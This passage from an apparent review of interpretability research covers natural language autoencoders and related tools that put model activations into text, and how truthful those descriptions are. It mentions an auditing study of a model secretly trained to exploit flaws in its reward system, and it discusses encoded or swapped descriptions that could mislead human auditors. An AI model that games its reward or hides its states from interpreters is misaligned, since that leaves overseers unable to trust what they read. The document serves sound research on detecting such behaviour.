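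Dingeto's remedy adds linear outputs to the model under study during its training. These outputs have to predict chosen facts from the activation vector, which keeps those facts readable. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and most of the benefit disappears within a few hundred steps of training without the extra outputs.

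### Confabulation on three open models

The rate of false claims stayed flat in the earlier training, though better reconstruction might have been expected to reduce it. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 1.5 8B, and found that confabulation, the invention of unsupported details, increased as reconstruction improved. Across the checkpoints of each run, FVE correlated with their confabulation index at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

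Both FVE and the index rise with training time, so a high correlation between them doesn't show that better reconstruction causes the false claims. The index also averages the share of claims that the source text doesn't support with the number of writing defects, such as repetition or contradictory statements. Measured separately, the share of unsupported claims still rose by up to 11 percentage points. The studies used different models and judges, which may explain why the rate stayed flat for Claude.

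In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. This measure checks claims only against the source text, so a correct statement about what the model plans to write next could count as unsupported.

The descriptions were nevertheless informative. A language model that read only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability a judge gave the right answer when it had the matching description with the probability it gave when it had the other one. Early in training, the natural log of the ratio of these probabilities rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. After this rise, the matching description made the right answer about 3.3 to 11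 times as probable as the other description did.

Lek and colleagues suggest that the loss is part of the problem because it doesn't account for some true information. Suppose an activation vector is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four directions. But right and left average to zero, so the best single guess still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for the description.

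Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the vector, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "horizontal" helps identify right as the original direction. The table compares Flow-NLA with the paper's own standard NLAs.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, standard | Writing defects per description, Flow-NLA |
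|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions on the source text. Most of their claims were still unsupported, however.

### Identifying a vector without describing it truly

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, which is that a description can score well on reconstruction even if it is wrong about what a state does. They consider a description that lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and also claims that the model is choosing a gentle way to break bad news. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the vector. The score rewards the claim about bad news only for moving the estimate closer to the vector,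 so a false account of the state's purpose would score as well if it moved the estimate to the same place.

The deletion test covers only claims about the input text, so it does not answer this objection. Šekrst and Geld add that the flat rate of false claims is evidence that the score puts little pressure on the verbalizer to be accurate.

Anthropic's best reply comes from experiments that change the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both descriptions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse"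 or "house".

The intervention is good evidence that the state at the line break affects the rhyme, but a high FVE alone would not have been. Šekrst and Geld also point out that steering cannot show what kind of state it is. In a similar experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description changed the model's answers. That result is consistent with the model believing something about its reward, but also with a simple representation of its instructions.

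Denamganaï proves a more general version of the objection. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in every description, and its reconstructor swapped them back before making its estimate. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would believe the opposite of the truth. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot rule out such a swap.

The warm start makes such an extreme case unlikely because it teaches both copies ordinary English. It also makes the accuracy of the descriptions depend heavily on the summaries used. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA that started from implausible summaries reached nearly the same reconstruction quality as a normal one, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

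To measure the problem directly, Denamganaï wrote short true accounts of conversations and edited one or two claims in each to produce false rivals. A language model then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. The result is a gain over the score with shuffled evidence:

gain = (score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score)

With a shuffled score of 0.50, for example, a score of 0.56 is a gain of 12%. Reading the NLA's descriptions gave a gain of 12% for Qwen 2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, while reading the conversation itself gave 92% to 100%. Picking out the right conversation from a set of different ones was much easier, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. The descriptions therefore identify a conversation fairly well but are a poor guide to which details are true.

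Other ways of turning vectors into text did not solve this. The logit lens, which lists the words that the model's output layer would predict from the vector, gave a gain of at most 7%. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activation vectors, gave 19%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles have problems with invented and vague answers. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may recover the input text from the vector and base its answer on that text.

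### Auditing tests and improved training

NLAs may still be useful for generating hypotheses that researchers then check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one to an automated auditor investigating a model that others had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system. With the NLA, the auditor could identify the cause of the model's odd habits without access to the training data. It did not do so reliably with an SAE. However, text from an NLA for a later layer mentioned some of these habits but not their common cause.

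Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed a broader set of auditing tests. In one, Qwen3-8B guessed a blog author's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations seem to contain knowledge that the model does not use when asked directly. An NLA may reveal less about a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both read the text.

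Another test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered wrongly after seeing a misleading hint. A judge read the NLA's description and estimated whether the hint had caused the mistake. Running the model again without the hint showed whether the judge was right. Scores improved early in training, but neither more training nor better methods raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little of this information. Denamganaï ran a similar test on two other models and found that their activations did contain it. A linear probe could read the hint's effect from the activation vector, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

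Bazzani and Mossing improved their NLA by giving the verbalizer activation vectors from 28 layers instead of one, adding a summary of earlier tokens, and ending with a short training phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This last phase made claims about the text considerably more accurate.

Rewarding accuracy throughout training worked less well, because the descriptions became vague. For an announcement by Cornell's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA's description included an invented student group at Berkeley. The description from the NLA trained for accuracy throughout was "academic event or presentation announcement", which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. Neuron labels involve the same trade-off between accuracy and detail, since a vague label is hard to contradict.

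Longer training did not always help. All the tracked scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and how the model reached its answers to maths problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. A description has limited space, and information that helps an auditor may do little to rebuild the vector.

NLAs can also describe vectors unlike those they trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the activation vectors of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Across four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected fourth word, here "queen", and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. Among combinations where the third word alone never led to the fourth, 77% to 82% of descriptions still named the fourth,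 so guessing "queen" from "woman" doesn't explain this result. An NLA therefore responds to the direction of a combined vector, which makes it a reasonable tool for describing steering vectors too.

### Writing examples and checking them with the original model

An NLA's score comes from a second trained model, so the two can develop a private code. De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoid this by having a model write examples instead of descriptions. A MAEM receives a direction v and writes a passage x. The original model, which stays unchanged, reads the passage, and the score is the highest cosine similarity between v and the activation vector h at any token t:

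s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

The MAEM starts as a copy of the original model, here Qwen3.6-27B. It learns first from pairs of directions and matching text, then from reinforcement learning that directly raises the score, and neither stage needs labels.

On activation vectors from new text, a single MAEM passage had an average cosine of 0.80 after subtracting the mean, and the best of 64 had 0.87. The best passage found by searching a corpus of ten million tokens reached 0.60. Each doubling of the corpus raised the cosine by about 0.025. If that rate continued, search would need roughly eight doublings, or 2.5 billion tokens, to match a single MAEM passage.

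De Schamphelaere and colleagues then tested whether the passages reveal what an unlabelled steering vector represents. They built difference-of-means vectors for 334 text concepts from *AxBench*, and separately trained vectors for 119 kinds of behaviour, such as personality traits. A language model read eight texts for each vector and chose the matching concept from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

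| Texts shown to the judge | *AxBench* concepts | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM passages | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Summary of words linked to the vector (J-lens) | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Best passages from ten million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Labelled texts about the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Texts from the untrained model | 19.5% | 13.2% |

The MAEM and the NLA did about equally well, and their confidence intervals overlap on both sets. The MAEM's passages averaged 49 tokens, compared with 194 for the NLA. Even a single MAEM passage identified 93.7% of the *AxBench* concepts.

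The test is favourable because the researchers built each vector to represent a single concept, so a judge could get a perfect score without learning anything about a direction's second or third meaning. Choosing from ten candidates is also easier than naming a concept, and Denamganaï's results show how much harder the choice can be when the wrong candidates are similar to the correct one.

The NLA did better than the MAEM on concepts that a text implies but never states. For factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, the NLA named that step 81.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the MAEM. For example, "bear" was the unstated step in a question about which state flag shows the large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair".

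### What an activating example proves

Anyone with the original model can run it on a MAEM passage and calculate the cosine to confirm that the text is sufficient to produce activation along the direction. This check doesn't require trusting a judge or reconstructor.

The result does not show which part of the passage is responsible. If a story about a grocery shop activates a latent at one token, the cause could be the shop, the sentence structure or the word just before. Changing one element and running the model again would help to tell these apart. A high cosine doesn't guarantee a high activation either. For an SAE latent with encoder direction w and constant b, the activation is

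ReLU(‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos(w, h) + b)

so it also depends on the length of the activation vector.

For this reason, De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured the activations of 512 latents directly. The best of eight MAEM passages activated 89% of them, and for about 30% it produced a stronger activation than any in the ten million tokens. For 6.5% of the latents, none of 64 passages worked. Failures were common for latents that respond to a position in a list or table, and almost absent for those that respond to a topic. Position latents require particular surrounding text, and a single direction may not contain enough information about it.

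Strong examples did not lead to better labels. An explainer wrote one label from MAEM passages and another from corpus text. A detection test identified only 38% of the activating passages with the MAEM-based labels, compared with 71% with the corpus-based labels. The MAEM-based labels produced fewer false positives, so they were specific but too narrow, which is a familiar problem with labels based only on a unit's strongest examples.

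Much of this is because the objective rewards only the single best match, not variety. By one measure of diversity, eight MAEM passages were equivalent to about 2.2 distinct texts, and eight corpus passages to about 2.9. Choosing a more varied set of MAEM passages did not close the gap between the labels, perhaps because the available passages didn't include the missing kinds of text.

Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.5 with legal citations and 0.3 with recipes. Training favours citations every time, although both activate the direction. If 1% of the MAEM's passages were still about recipes, the chance that 64 passages include none would be

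0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53

If training had removed recipes altogether, no number of passages would reveal them, so failing to find a second concept is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

A random sample of real text limits how common a missed concept is likely to be. If recipes make up 3% of the passages that activate a unit, a random sample of 100 activating passages has about a 5% chance of containing none. Passages written by the MAEM don't provide this limit, because how often it writes about a concept need not match how often that concept activates the unit in real text.
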